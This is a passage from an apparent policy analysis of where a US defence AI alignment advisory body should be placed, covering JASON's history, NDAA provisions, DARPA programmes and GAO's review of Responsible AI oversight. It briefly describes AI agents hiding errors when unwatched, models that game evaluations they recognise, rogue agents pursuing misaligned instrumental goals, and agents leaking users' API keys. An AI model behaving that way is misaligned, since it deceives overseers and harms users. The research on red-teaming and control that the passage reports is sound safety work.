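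An honest study would have to consider the AI office's move under Michael. If the members concluded that the move was a mistake and that the office should report to the Deputy Secretary again, they would be advising the Secretary to take it away from the official who supports their work and decides whether their meetings are open. If they concluded that the present arrangement is best, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the evidence had persuaded them or they had wanted to avoid a quarrel.

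The department has already described the study in a way that favours speed. Congress asked for the best organisational structure, but when the Department of War announced the appointments, it said the board would focus on "accelerating digital solutions" and on improving and securing its software delivery. This may just be a press officer's choice of words. Still, whoever writes a panel's task can change the question it answers, and an alignment panel asked how to field an agent faster would write a different report from one asked whether to field it.

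No findings from the study appear to be public yet. If the board recommends moving the AI office, that will be good evidence that advisers can disagree with the undersecretary who hosts them.

### How the office ended JASON's contract in 2019

The office has previously dropped a group of advisers called JASON, which in 2019 worked through a contract held by MITRE, a nonprofit company that runs research centres for the government. According to an unnamed official quoted in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019), the main contract did not pay for any studies, but it let any government agency commission one by placing an order, in effect a small contract of its own. Agencies that had used JASON included the Central Intelligence Agency, the Census Bureau and the Department of Health and Human Services.

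The five-year contract was due to expire on 31 March 2019. The department had started to replace it in November 2018, invited bids, and planned to announce the winner in mid-March, but it cancelled the competition on 28 March. It offered instead to pay for a single study, under a contract that other agencies could not use. Most people learned of this on 9 April, when Representative Jim Cooper raised it at a congressional hearing.

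#### The stated reason

A spokesperson, Heather Babb, told Defense News that the department's requirements had changed and that the undersecretary's office now needed "only one study, rather than multiple studies". She said the decision made "the most economic sense" and that the department remained committed to independent technical advice.

This explains why the office might want to buy fewer studies, but not why other agencies should lose the means to buy theirs. The office paid for the programme's administration and may have wanted to stop, but it could have asked the other agencies to share the cost. They also had only three days to arrange anything else.

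Aftergood, who wrote for the Federation of American Scientists, a science and security policy group, saw the decision as part of a wider move against independent advice. He noted that the Navy had recently closed its own research advisory committee. Others thought JASON mattered less than its admirers claimed. A former intelligence official told Defense News of seeing only one JASON study in more than ten years, and said its findings "didn't really represent reality". Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, thought cutting off scientific expertise was "problematic" but wanted to know who had commissioned the studies and whether policymakers could use them.

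Nobody has shown that a particular unwelcome finding led to the cancellation. But it depended heavily on one person, Mike Griffin, the undersecretary at the time. He refused to renew the sponsorship, according to a 2020 article by the Federation of American Scientists.

#### The rescue

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear warheads, had the most immediate problem. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Cans JASON Even As Group Works Three Studies For NNSA* reported that the agency was planning or considering three JASON studies, on the cyber security of operating equipment, the detection of nuclear explosions and the ageing of plutonium.

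The agency therefore moved to take over the contract, and had published a notice saying so by 25 April. It later planned to keep the group for another year, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA to Contract for More JASON Work by April*. JASON completed some work for the agency in 2019, including a study of ageing in plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons.

JASON survived because another agency wanted its work, could fund it and could handle classified research. An alignment body whose only customer was the undersecretary would have had no other agency to keep it going.

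### Whether Congress can usefully force a sponsor

On 3 May 2019, members of both parties in the House and Senate asked the department to find JASON a permanent home. They suggested the research and engineering office, the acquisition and sustainment office (which manages weapons buying and upkeep), or the NNSA. Aftergood doubted that JASON should return to the research office, its old sponsor. If that office had no interest in JASON's work, he wrote for the Federation of American Scientists, "it would be pointless to compel continued sponsorship of the group there".

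In the NDAA for fiscal year 2020, Congress ordered the department to make an arrangement with JASON. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the negotiators wanted a contract similar to the earlier ones and that, under the law, the acquisition undersecretary was expected to manage it instead of the research office. The group was to advise on subjects that included "existential and technologically-amplified threats to national security". Loss of control of an advanced AI system would fit that description well.

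At first, events seemed to support Aftergood. Despite the order, the department requested no money for JASON in its next budget, for fiscal year 2021, and the House had to add $3 million for the group's overheads. The department was indifferent and did as little as it could to obey Congress, even after the job had gone to a different undersecretary.

The later record is better. Defense Daily reported a new contract, worth up to about $47 million, to support JASON on behalf of the acquisition undersecretary, with work expected to run until September 2026. In March 2026 the department ordered another year of administrative support for up to $7.0 million, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026), an entry in a database of government contracts. Compulsion therefore helped, because it preserved the group and its contract through at least two changes of administration, so any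 agency that did want advice could still ask for it.

This is an imperfect test of Aftergood's argument, which was about compelling the same office to continue, because under the law a different office was to take over. A contract also doesn't show that officials read the studies or acted on them. Congress can probably keep an alignment body running against its host's wishes if it checks the budget every year, but it can't make the host take an interest in the work.

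JASON's current position is a little uncertain. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* reproduces a May 2026 notice in which the department looked for a contractor to run the programme after 27 August, when it expected MITRE's contract to expire. The department planned to consider only university and federally funded research centres, because it wanted unbiased research. No award appears to be public, but the order placed in March runs to the end of February 2027, so the group may still have support while the department chooses.

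### What JASON told the department about AI in 2017

In January 2017 the JASON advisory group completed a study of AI for the assistant secretary who then ran research and engineering. The office had asked the group to explain recent advances to technically trained readers, describe how those advances might relate to artificial general intelligence, and suggest which basic research the department should support.

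JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) was dismissive about the largest risks. "To most computer scientists," the members wrote, claims that AI posed an existential threat "seem at best uninformed". They gave three main reasons:

- Such predictions came from AGI, a small research area that got more public attention than its results deserved.
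- The methods behind recent progress, chiefly deep learning, might affect AGI "only modestly". Deep learning trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data.
- Military systems such as unmanned aircraft followed complicated rules and were not a step towards machines that set their own goals.

JASON also quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers who, considering the period up to 2030, had found no cause for concern about an imminent threat to humankind and thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* quoted a further finding that AGI was "at most a small part of AI's relevance to the DoD mission".

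JASON was much more worried about ordinary reliability. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can check its response to every possible input. JASON gave the example of a network that correctly identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added a pattern that resembled random noise and was too faint for a person to notice, the network identified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

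JASON thought a mistake of this kind might be tolerable in some commercial products but probably not in military ones. It warned that the difficulty of verifying deep learning could be a "roadblock" to the department's use of it, especially in lethal systems. It suggested making the network one component of a larger system in which other components supervise it.

#### How the study looks now

JASON's engineering warnings have proved sound, and the problem is worse than JASON described when a model behaves differently in tests than in real use.

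JASON expected deep learning to have only a modest effect on AGI, and that judgement has held up poorly. The general-purpose models now in use across the department grew out of deep learning. They write software, answer questions on most subjects and work as agents towards goals that people give them. Congress has ordered the AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare for AGI.

JASON was partly right. AI hasn't endangered humanity since 2017, and the period that the quoted panel considered has a few years left. But JASON argued against worrying on the grounds that general AI was a small field with no sign of a breakthrough. That is no longer true, so an official who relied on the study today would be relying on a conclusion that has lost its main support.

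JASON picked its own members and had no obvious reason to please its sponsor, so political pressure probably doesn't explain the error. The study's setup probably contributed, because the office limited it to unclassified basic research and most of the briefers were academics. JASON fairly summarized what most computer scientists thought in 2016, but that view turned out to be a poor forecast. An alignment body should include people who disagree with the prevailing view, and it should revisit its forecasts every year or so, which a single study cannot do even if it is independent.

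The episode is also modest evidence in favour of this host. An earlier version of the office paid for a study that criticised the reliability of deep learning, then a fashionable technology, and allowed its public release. However, the criticism did little harm to the office, because the department had far fewer deep-learning systems to delay in 2017 than it has now.

### What the fiscal 2027 bill would change

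Section 221 of Senate Bill 4784 would require the Secretary to "establish and maintain" STIB, acting through the research and engineering undersecretary, so a later Secretary could not lawfully abolish the board by memo. The board now has 33 members and could have up to 50, which would leave room to add alignment specialists. Members would receive travel costs but no pay.

The same section would give the undersecretary a good deal of control over the board. He would supply its executive director and staff and decide when its public charter needed updating, and he could waive the normal limit of two consecutive terms. Members would serve terms of one to four years, but the department would have to renew each appointment annually. It could therefore drop a persistent critic after a year by not renewing the appointment.

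Section 213 would return JASON to the research and engineering undersecretary, seven years after that office dropped it. The contracts database already lists the undersecretary's office as having placed the March 2026 order, so the change may partly confirm existing practice. Current law refers to "all or a portion" of the overhead costs, while the new wording would refer to the overhead and infrastructure costs that JASON needs to deliver its assessments. The department could arrange for other agencies that use the group regularly to pay a proportional share. This seems a fair answer to the 2019 complaint about cost, and it would give those agencies more reason to keep the group. The section would also add an end date of 31 December 2035 to one paragraph of the earlier law, but that date does not appear to apply to JASON itself.

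Both provisions survived in some form. The final text from the U.S. House of Representatives has a section 213 on writing STIB into law and a section 223 on JASON's advisory role, under the same headings as in the Senate bill. The negotiators may have changed the details, such as the size of the board or the choice of sponsor.

None of this is law yet. According to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, the House Rules Committee planned to consider the final text on 9 December, while the Senate wanted to combine the NDAA with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded. The two chambers had not agreed on how to pass the bill, but Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961, so some version will probably become law.

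### A STIB panel or a separate contract

If the body is placed under this undersecretary, it could be a panel of STIB or a separate group on a contract like JASON's. The choice would affect its independence in several ways.

| | Panel of STIB, under the Senate bill | Group on a contract like JASON's |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses members | The department | The existing members |
| Who chooses the questions | Senior officials and Congress | Any agency that orders a study |
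| Who pays | Mainly the undersecretary's office | The agencies that order studies, with the department covering overheads |
| Who reads the findings first | The full board, then the undersecretary | The agency that ordered the study |
| Who can end it | Probably the undersecretary, for a panel | The office that holds the contract, unless a law requires one |

A panel would be easier to start, since the board already has staff and a chair. But the contract looks better for a body whose findings the undersecretary may dislike. It would let members choose colleagues who understand alignment and let other agencies commission a study that he did not want.

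One weakness of the contract is that sponsors can keep the results to themselves. Most of JASON's reports are classified or otherwise restricted. The Department of Agriculture refused to release even an unclassified JASON report on crop production, saying it was part of the department's internal deliberations. An alignment body's contract should therefore let the members send a serious finding to the Deputy Secretary and the congressional defence committees, whichever agency paid for the study.

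The contract should also name a second agency that could take it over, and require the host to give several months' notice before letting it lapse. The NNSA would be a reasonable choice because it has done this once already. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. JASON has about 70 members, so the $7.0 million order for a year's administration comes to roughly $100,000 per member. At that rate, a group of 20 would need about $2 million a year for administration, not counting studies. The actual figure would be somewhat higher, because even a small group needs secure rooms and a security officer.

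## Placement at DARPA

DARPA would be a good place to find out whether a suspected fault in an AI system is real, but a poor one for monitoring systems in use, because the agency works through temporary projects and has no say in which systems the armed services deploy.

President Eisenhower created DARPA, first called ARPA, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Its express purpose was to prevent technological surprise, according to Arizona State University's *ASU experts inform national security research priorities* (2020). An alignment body would have a similar purpose, but it would try to prevent surprises from the department's own systems.

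### How DARPA works

A DARPA programme manager picks a technical problem, wins approval for a programme, and pays universities and companies to do the research. The managers don't stay long. In a DARPA oral history, former director Larry Lynn said the policy was that people should think about finding another job after four years and be gone by five, so about a fifth of the staff would leave every year. He admitted it didn't work that smoothly, because people who rose to run an office could stay longer and some others refused to go.

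Turnover among DARPA's managers keeps bringing in people who know the latest research, which is valuable in a field that changes as fast as AI. But a manager who agreed to host an advisory body would probably leave within a few years, and the next one would arrive with a different problem to solve.

The programmes have end dates too, usually a few years after they start. Teams often compete, and DARPA drops some along the way. When a programme ends, the agency hopes an armed service, another agency or a company will take up the results.

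If the advisory body suspected that AI agents hide their errors when nobody seems to be checking, a DARPA manager could pay one team to build such agents and another to design tests that catch them. After two or three years, the department would have a working test and a fair idea of how common the problem was. But if a commander asked in the meantime whether to switch off an agent, nobody at DARPA would be responsible for answering or have the authority to order the shutdown.

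### How close the research comes to loss of control

DARPA's work on the security of military AI mostly concerns attacks by enemies. In March 2025 it announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a 24-month programme to build an exemplar "red team", a group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. SABER's teams are to attack complete systems in realistic conditions.

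SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four stages of AI red teaming at DARPA. After four months of planning, the teams spend nine months attacking unmanned ground vehicles, then repeat the exercise with drones and write up the tactics that worked. They can target the sensors, the data links or the surroundings as well as the model. No results from the exercises appear to be public.

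SABER doesn't cover the chatbots and agents that most alignment researchers worry about. DARPA told a prospective bidder in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that language models were outside the scenarios. SABER focuses on "discriminative" AI, which sorts inputs into categories, such as tank or truck. The program could show that an enemy can fool a drone, but it would reveal little about a system that pursues the wrong goal without enemy interference.

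A second programme, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), does cover generative AI. DARPA's *AIQ* criticises evaluators for giving AI systems the kind of quizzes they would give a person, although a model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords it. The researchers are testing whether mathematics and better measurement can guarantee when a capability will appear and when it won't. Early products include tools from a contractor, Kitware, that generate new test questions. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* said the company would present the tools in a workshop poster in December 2025.

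A guarantee that a model cannot do something dangerous would be more useful to an alignment body than any number of good test scores. But AIQ is about a model's capabilities, and the body would also need to know what the model is inclined to do.

#### Groups of agents

DICE (Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence) deals directly with loss of control. DARPA wants large groups of AI agents to divide up a mission among themselves, with no central controller, "while remaining under our control". The groups would have to cope with captured or broken agents and, according to DARPA's *DICE*, with "rogue" agents that develop "misaligned instrumental goals". An instrumental goal is one that a system adopts to achieve another goal, such as gaining access to more computers to finish a task.

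In *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, presented to prospective bidders in May 2026, the programme's manager, Jha (2026), argued that a group of agents left to evolve without outside control will drift away from its purpose. One of his examples was Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some agents revealed their users' API keys, the codes that let software use an online account. But people may have prompted some of the misbehaviour, which weakens this evidence. Jha also cited an analysis that classed only 15.3% of the active agents as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by humans.

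DICE's researchers will try two kinds of control. Agents will check information with one another, so that a few compromised members can't mislead the rest. Each agent will also have its own controller to keep it in its assigned role, perhaps by adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs. Jha's provisional targets become much harder over the programme's three phases:

| | Phase 1 (9 months) | Phase 2 (15 months) | Phase 3 (12 months) |
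|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the group | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Steps for which an agent keeps to its role | 1,000 | 1,000 under attack | 10,000 under attack |
| How recovery time grows with the number of agents, N | N² | N log N | N |

The last row covers how long the group takes to regain its original success rate after some agents fail or change sides. In the first phase, doubling the number of agents could quadruple that time, but by the third phase it should at most double it.

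DARPA also bars any organisation that leads the testing from building the agents, and an alignment body would benefit from the same rule. All the work will take place in simulation. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* set a deadline of 25 August 2026 for full proposals, so useful results are probably at least a year away.

#### AI Forge

The broadest effort is AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the government's centre for AI standards. Its first list of research problems, in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), covers understanding models, controlling them and protecting them from attack. DARPA names misalignment as a reason to contain agents, and warns that capable agents can "game" an evaluation once they learn they are in one. It also wants to prepare to keep "meaningful human control over future, more capable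 AI systems".

A second list, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, includes controlling AI that carries out its own research and development. This is about as close as any public DARPA project comes to addressing loss of control.

Universities propose the projects, and a council led by DARPA and NSF chooses among them. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, awards last 12 months, and the first round was limited to $1.5 million per project. Because the research is unclassified, permanent residents can lead projects and some other foreign researchers can join them. This opens the work to many alignment researchers who could not get a clearance. An undated count on the same site showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes.

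Some people in the alignment field have welcomed the programme. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called its foundational work "a crucial step" towards getting alignment research into government and military use. That seems fair, but neither AI Forge nor DICE gives anyone the job of checking the models already on the department's networks.

### DARPA's groups of outside scientists

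DARPA has long taken advice from outsiders. In 1987 it set up the Information Science and Technology (ISAT) study group to assess the state of computing independently. *Todd Coleman joins prestigious ISAT study* (Kelly, 2009) described a group of about 30 scientists and engineers who join at DARPA's invitation and serve staggered three-year terms. ISAT was still taking new members in 2024, when *CCC Council Member Pamela Wisniewski Appointed to DARPA ISAT Study Group* (Jean-Charles, 2024) announced an appointment.

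In Kelly's account, ISAT nominates topics in the summer, chooses them in the autumn or early winter, and runs three large studies in the spring and early summer, ending with a week-long retreat in August. The chair expected every member to propose leading or co-leading at least one study during a term, so many of the ideas probably come from the members. It is less clear who makes the final choice. The studies are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which subjects DARPA has turned down.

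An alignment question could suit ISAT. The chair told Kelly that he wanted members to look at future problems that the department "is not putting much energy into at present". But the report on a topic nominated in June would arrive 14 months later, too late for an urgent fault. ISAT also exists to advise DARPA on what to research, so if it concluded that the Navy should withdraw a system, its report would go to DARPA, which cannot withdraw it.

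DARPA also supports the Defense Science Study Group. In a history from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), the group's organiser recalled asking its first members in December 1985 what they required before they would take part. They wanted a different name for the group and no contact with "Star Wars", President Reagan's missile defence programme, or with its money. He agreed, and 11 DARPA directors went on to support the group. Candidates for an alignment body could also set conditions before they accept, when their bargaining power is greatest.

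### How JASON lost DARPA's support

JASON started in 1960 with ARPA's backing, and the agency remained its main sponsor for about four decades. Members spent several weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, working on problems from DARPA and other agencies.

In late 2001, the year Tony Tether became director, DARPA insisted that JASON admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. The group had always chosen its own members. It refused because it decided the three did not meet its standards, and DARPA cancelled the contract, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002). Gizmodo's *Pentagon Pulls Funding for Team of Academics* names Tether as the person who withdrew the funding of $1.5 million a year.

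DARPA's spokeswoman, Jan Walker, gave a different reason in *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers* (Puzzanghera, 2002), saying that JASON had kept its focus on physics when the agency needed help with information technology. She would not discuss the three candidates, and Tether declined to comment. JASON members replied that nearly 40% of them had doctorates in fields other than physics and that the group had written ten reports on biology between 1997 and 2001. This shows that they weren't all physicists, but not that they knew enough about computing.

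The two explanations are compatible, because a director who wanted more computing expertise might well try to add two technology executives. Others suspected politics, since some of JASON's findings conflicted with the Bush administration's views on missile defence and nuclear testing. But there is no public evidence that a particular finding prompted the demand. The quarrel over members was probably the immediate cause. Every detailed account of the quarrel seems to come from JASON's side, though DARPA did not deny it when it had the chance.

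In a letter reprinted in AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002), Representative Rush Holt argued that letting the department choose members "would compromise the objectivity and independence of the group's advice". Three newcomers could not have outvoted a group of 40 or 50, but accepting them under threat would have shown everyone in JASON that the next threat might work too. JASON kept its right to choose its own members only because it was willing to lose its sponsor and the research and engineering office was willing to take over as sponsor. Even so, the steering committee's chair, Steven Koonin, told Puzzanghera that the break had delayed important studies, including some on counterterrorism.

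DARPA's complaint about JASON's membership had some merit. JASON required members to be tenured professors at research universities, which would exclude many people who now study alignment at companies and nonprofits. Members who choose their own colleagues can also easily keep choosing people like themselves. An alignment body's contract could let the host specify what expertise is missing and let the members find people who have it.

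### Whether distance from procurement helps

DARPA does not have to deliver weapons to the services on a schedule, so its managers can admit that a technology is flawed without delaying a purchase of their own. DARPA's *SABER*, for example, states that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown", which an official about to sign a contract for such systems would be less likely to put in writing.

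Support from a senior official can add to this freedom. Tether recalled in DARPA's *Dr. Tony Tether* that Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, repeatedly told the department's comptroller to leave the agency's money alone. "The bureaucracy couldn't get to us," he said. DARPA now has to satisfy Michael's yearly review.

The agency also has its own reasons to be optimistic about AI. It is funding groups of up to 100,000 autonomous agents, which an alignment body might want to question. NSF describes AI Forge as a test of whether this research can speed up the adoption of AI, and eight leading AI companies helped agree on the first list of problems. One item on that list concerns models that keep learning while in use, so their behaviour could change after testers have approved them. On that item, DARPA "takes the position" that the operational benefits outweigh the risks. An independent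 adviser would want to examine that judgement before accepting it.

The larger difficulty is that nobody has to act on DARPA's findings. SABER's manager hoped to start a department-wide red-teaming effort, and his partners included Cyber Command, the National Security Agency and the operational test office. About two months after DARPA announced the programme, Hegseth ordered the cuts to the test office. SABER may well produce an excellent method, but the test office, one of the offices best placed to use it, now has far fewer people. AI Forge has a better chance of being useful, because the AI office and the main services are among its sponsors and can follow the work from the start, although they are still free to ignore it.

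JASON's review of the "hafnium bomb", a proposed hand-grenade-sized weapon with the power of a small atomic bomb, had a better outcome. According to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, the scientists found "fatal flaws" in the idea, and Congress soon ended the programme. Their candid finding saved money because the people who read it controlled the budget.

For an advisory body, the lack of an owner probably matters more than the gain in candour, so it would do better to sit elsewhere and bring its research questions to DARPA. AI Forge's sponsors plan to revisit their list every six months, which would give the body a regular chance to propose a question. University teams could then develop a test in the open, and the body's cleared members could run it on systems those teams are not allowed to see.

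## Placement in the Chief Digital and AI Office

An advisory body in the AI office would have the closest view of the AI that the department already uses, and probably the quickest way to fix a faulty system. But it would have very little protection there, because the office exists to speed up adoption and most of the posts for its own AI safety staff were empty in early 2026.

### What the office could offer

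The AI office runs GenAI.mil. People had entered nearly 40 million prompts by the time the platform reached 1 million users, according to the office, formerly called CDAO. An advisory body inside the office could search the platform's records to find out how often the models conceal a mistake, provided the office keeps the conversations and not just a count of them. Anthropic found three cases of unauthorised access by scanning its own transcripts in this way. A body elsewhere in the department would first have to find out what records exist and then ask for them.

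The office also keeps the most complete list of the department's AI. GAO's review *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) gives the office's count of 378 reported uses as of February. A "use" is a specific situation in which someone employs AI, such as finding objects in video. Officials were still collecting information and thought the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Still, the list would be the best starting point for an adviser who wanted to know which units are trying out AI agents.

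The office also houses the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for command and control and for combining intelligence. If the advisory body found that an update had made Maven less reliable, the programme's director could probably ask Palantir to reverse the update without involving another part of the department.

Having advisers close to designers matters most when projects move fast. According to the office's history, Swarm Forge, a drone project with US Special Operations Command, went from development to use by trained operators in 90 days. A STIB panel might report to the full board only twice in that time. Another project, Agent Network, aims to give Indo-Pacific Command its first AI agents for targeting within a year. While the design was still easy to change, advisers working nearby could ask the designers what an agent may do without a person's approval.

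### From the Joint AI Center to the Super Intelligence Office

The department set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018. By 2021 three other groups were doing related work: the chief data officer, the Defense Digital Service, and Advana, an analytics programme under the comptroller. The department then combined the four under one chief, who reported directly to the Deputy Secretary under guidance issued in December 2021. It closed the Joint AI Center in 2022.

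Feinberg ended the office's direct line on 14 August 2025 by moving it under the research and engineering undersecretary. In CDAO (2025), officials said the move would "accelerate Department-wide AI transformation" and help carry out the White House's AI Action Plan. The Congressional Research Service saw it as a demotion. Both views have merit, since AI can get more attention across the department while the official in charge of it loses rank. An adviser with bad news to deliver would care more about the official's rank.

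The renaming in November 2026 changed less. President Trump's September executive order, which led to it, defines "super intelligence" as covering the same technologies as the old term, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). Researchers usually reserve it for hypothetical systems that exceed human-level general intelligence. An alignment body would have to use the term carefully in its memos, because readers might now take it to include ordinary tools such as a chatbot that drafts emails.

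The loss of public information is a bigger concern, because an adviser who discovers a fault needs to know whom to call. Vincent found that the office's redesigned website named only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, Andy Mapes. An anonymous source told her that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directed the Maven Smart System programme and that several other senior posts were empty. The department's spokespersons would not confirm who was running Maven. Savan Kong, the department's former chief experience officer, accepted that reorganising is normal but said that who runs such a programme "isn't a minor detail".

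The gaps may not last, since the office was still changing the website in late November. Congress may also require the department to publish some information. The House adopted an amendment from Representative Carson that would require the department to publish unclassified summaries of its twice-yearly reports on policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, "to the maximum extent practicable". House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists it among the amendments to the NDAA for fiscal year 2027.

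### Adoption as the mission

The office's stated mission is "accelerating DoW adoption of data, analytics, and artificial intelligence". It groups its work under speed, focus and trust. It promises to take "calculated risks" under speed, and "secure and responsible" systems with people as "the ultimate decision-makers" under trust. When Stanley announced the new name, he said, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes," according to the release that Newsroom America reprinted.

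Safety is part of this mission as a way to get people to use AI. The department calls its approach to safe and trustworthy systems "Responsible AI". According to GAO, the department expected in its 2022 plan that Responsible AI would overcome "uncertainty and hesitancy" and so speed up adoption.

For most faults this reasoning is sound. A soldier who sees a targeting tool mistake a truck for a tank may stop using it, so a test that catches the error beforehand helps both safety and adoption. The two goals conflict when users are right to hesitate. If a model passed every test but the advisory body suspected that the model could recognise the tests, the body should advise trusting it less. That advice would make the office's task harder, and the office would have to accept it from its own staff.

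The January 2026 strategy complicates matters further by tying "Responsible AI" to models without usage policies that limit lawful military uses.

### GAO's review of Responsible AI

GAO did the review because a Senate report on the NDAA for fiscal year 2025 asked it to examine how the department was carrying out and overseeing its guidance on Responsible AI. From September 2024 to October 2026, the auditors read the guidance, spoke to officials, and surveyed ten components (the military services, agencies and commands that make up the department).

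The Chief Digital and AI Office writes guidance, and components across the Defense Department carry it out with their own staff and money. Within the office, a Policy Branch tests uses of AI against existing policy to find gaps and safety problems, and a Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect lessons from across the department. The Responsible AI Division comes closest to an alignment body. Officials told GAO that its task was to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, while also "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers". The same few people therefore had to look for problems in AI systems and remove obstacles to adopting them.

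#### Seven empty posts

A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist. Only three were filled as of February 2026, according to GAO's review, which both Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) and Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) cite. Officials told GAO that the office was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" while it restructured after moving under the undersecretary.

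That left one person for every 126 reported uses of AI. This ratio slightly overstates the shortage, because the components have their own Responsible AI leads, but three people could not have examined many systems closely. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan, 29 were still unfinished in April 2026.

The division is probably the best available guide to how an alignment body would fare in this office. Hegseth had to sign an order to shrink the operational test office, and the order drew objections from Congress and an audit. The AI office lost most of its safety capacity because posts stayed empty, which drew much less attention. There is no public evidence that anyone wanted to silence the division, and restructuring does make hiring difficult. But an advisory body with seven of its ten seats empty could do very little, whatever the reason.

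#### A council that stopped meeting

The Responsible AI Working Council has brought together staff from across the department since May 2021, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials at the AI office blamed competing work, including related projects such as a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risk.

The gap still did some harm. Officials from four components said they ran into problems in those months that "would have benefited from collaboration". Bot Mutiny reported that the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its part of the 2022 plan, and that the Air Force struggled to learn from other components while setting up its own oversight. The council has met again since, but it has no charter to define its purpose or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it "is at risk of lapsing again".

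The council stopped meeting under the previous administration and resumed in the month that Feinberg moved the office. For nearly all of that gap, the head of the AI office reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, so direct access did not keep the council active. Neither the move nor the January 2026 strategy can explain why the council stopped meeting, because both came later. A fixed meeting schedule in a charter might have helped more.

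#### Ten selected uses

GAO asked each of ten Defense Department components about one use of AI. Five were armed services (the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force) and two were commands (Cyber Command and Special Operations Command). The other three were the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

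| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Guidance that sets up an oversight body | Nine had it or had begun work on it |
| Guidance that sets up oversight activities | Seven had taken steps towards it |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, and three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some, and four had not |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI principles | Four said their selected use had none |

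The answers on monitoring bear most directly on loss of control, because someone has to notice a system's behaviour before anyone can correct it. The three respondents who did not know may have assumed, perhaps correctly, that another office would handle monitoring, but if every office assumes this, nobody monitors the system. Four respondents had not identified operational risks, and the survey answers don't show whether their offices had looked for any.

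Ten uses out of at least 378 cannot represent the department, as GAO cautioned. The survey also closed on 14 August 2025, the day Feinberg moved the office. GAO updated its summaries of the ten uses with information up to March 2026, but the answers in the table mostly describe the department before the January strategy required it to move faster.

Two comments from the components would interest an alignment body. The Marine Corps said that the tools for Responsible AI were not available on classified systems. This was a problem in 2025 and is a larger one now that the department has agreements to put commercial models on its Secret and Top Secret networks. The Air Force said that it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. The AI office is well placed to press for more because it could do so before the department agrees to use a model.

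#### The recommendations

GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and address the division's shortage of staff. The department agreed to both in an email. GAO lists both recommendations as open, and EconoTimes reported that the department had set no completion date.

The office's record with earlier auditors suggests that the charter will come first. In March 2024 it set up a yearly review of its AI strategy, which GAO accepted as meeting an earlier recommendation. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2025) examined how the office governs and buys AI and made a two-part recommendation. By the time the evaluation came out, the office had completed one part and had either agreed to act on the other or proposed a way to do so.

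Recommendations that need people and money, the main things an advisory body would need, have gone more slowly. GAO asked the office for a timetable for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department agreed only in part, said it needed more funding, and planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026. It had sent GAO no update by September 2025, and the recommendation was still open in May 2026. GAO has suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out this and other earlier recommendations on AI.

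### The model assessment team

Section 1533 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 gives the office a second job that overlaps with an alignment body's. It requires the Secretary to create a "cross-functional team", led by the office's head, to assess AI models (text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025).

The team must write a standard method for assessing the models that the department already uses, and guidelines for evaluating those it may use later. It must decide how thoroughly to assess a model according to the risk of the intended use. It must also design a process for reviewing and approving uses of AI. Its members come from the services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the chief information officer's staff and the undersecretary's office. The law sets these deadlines:

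| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
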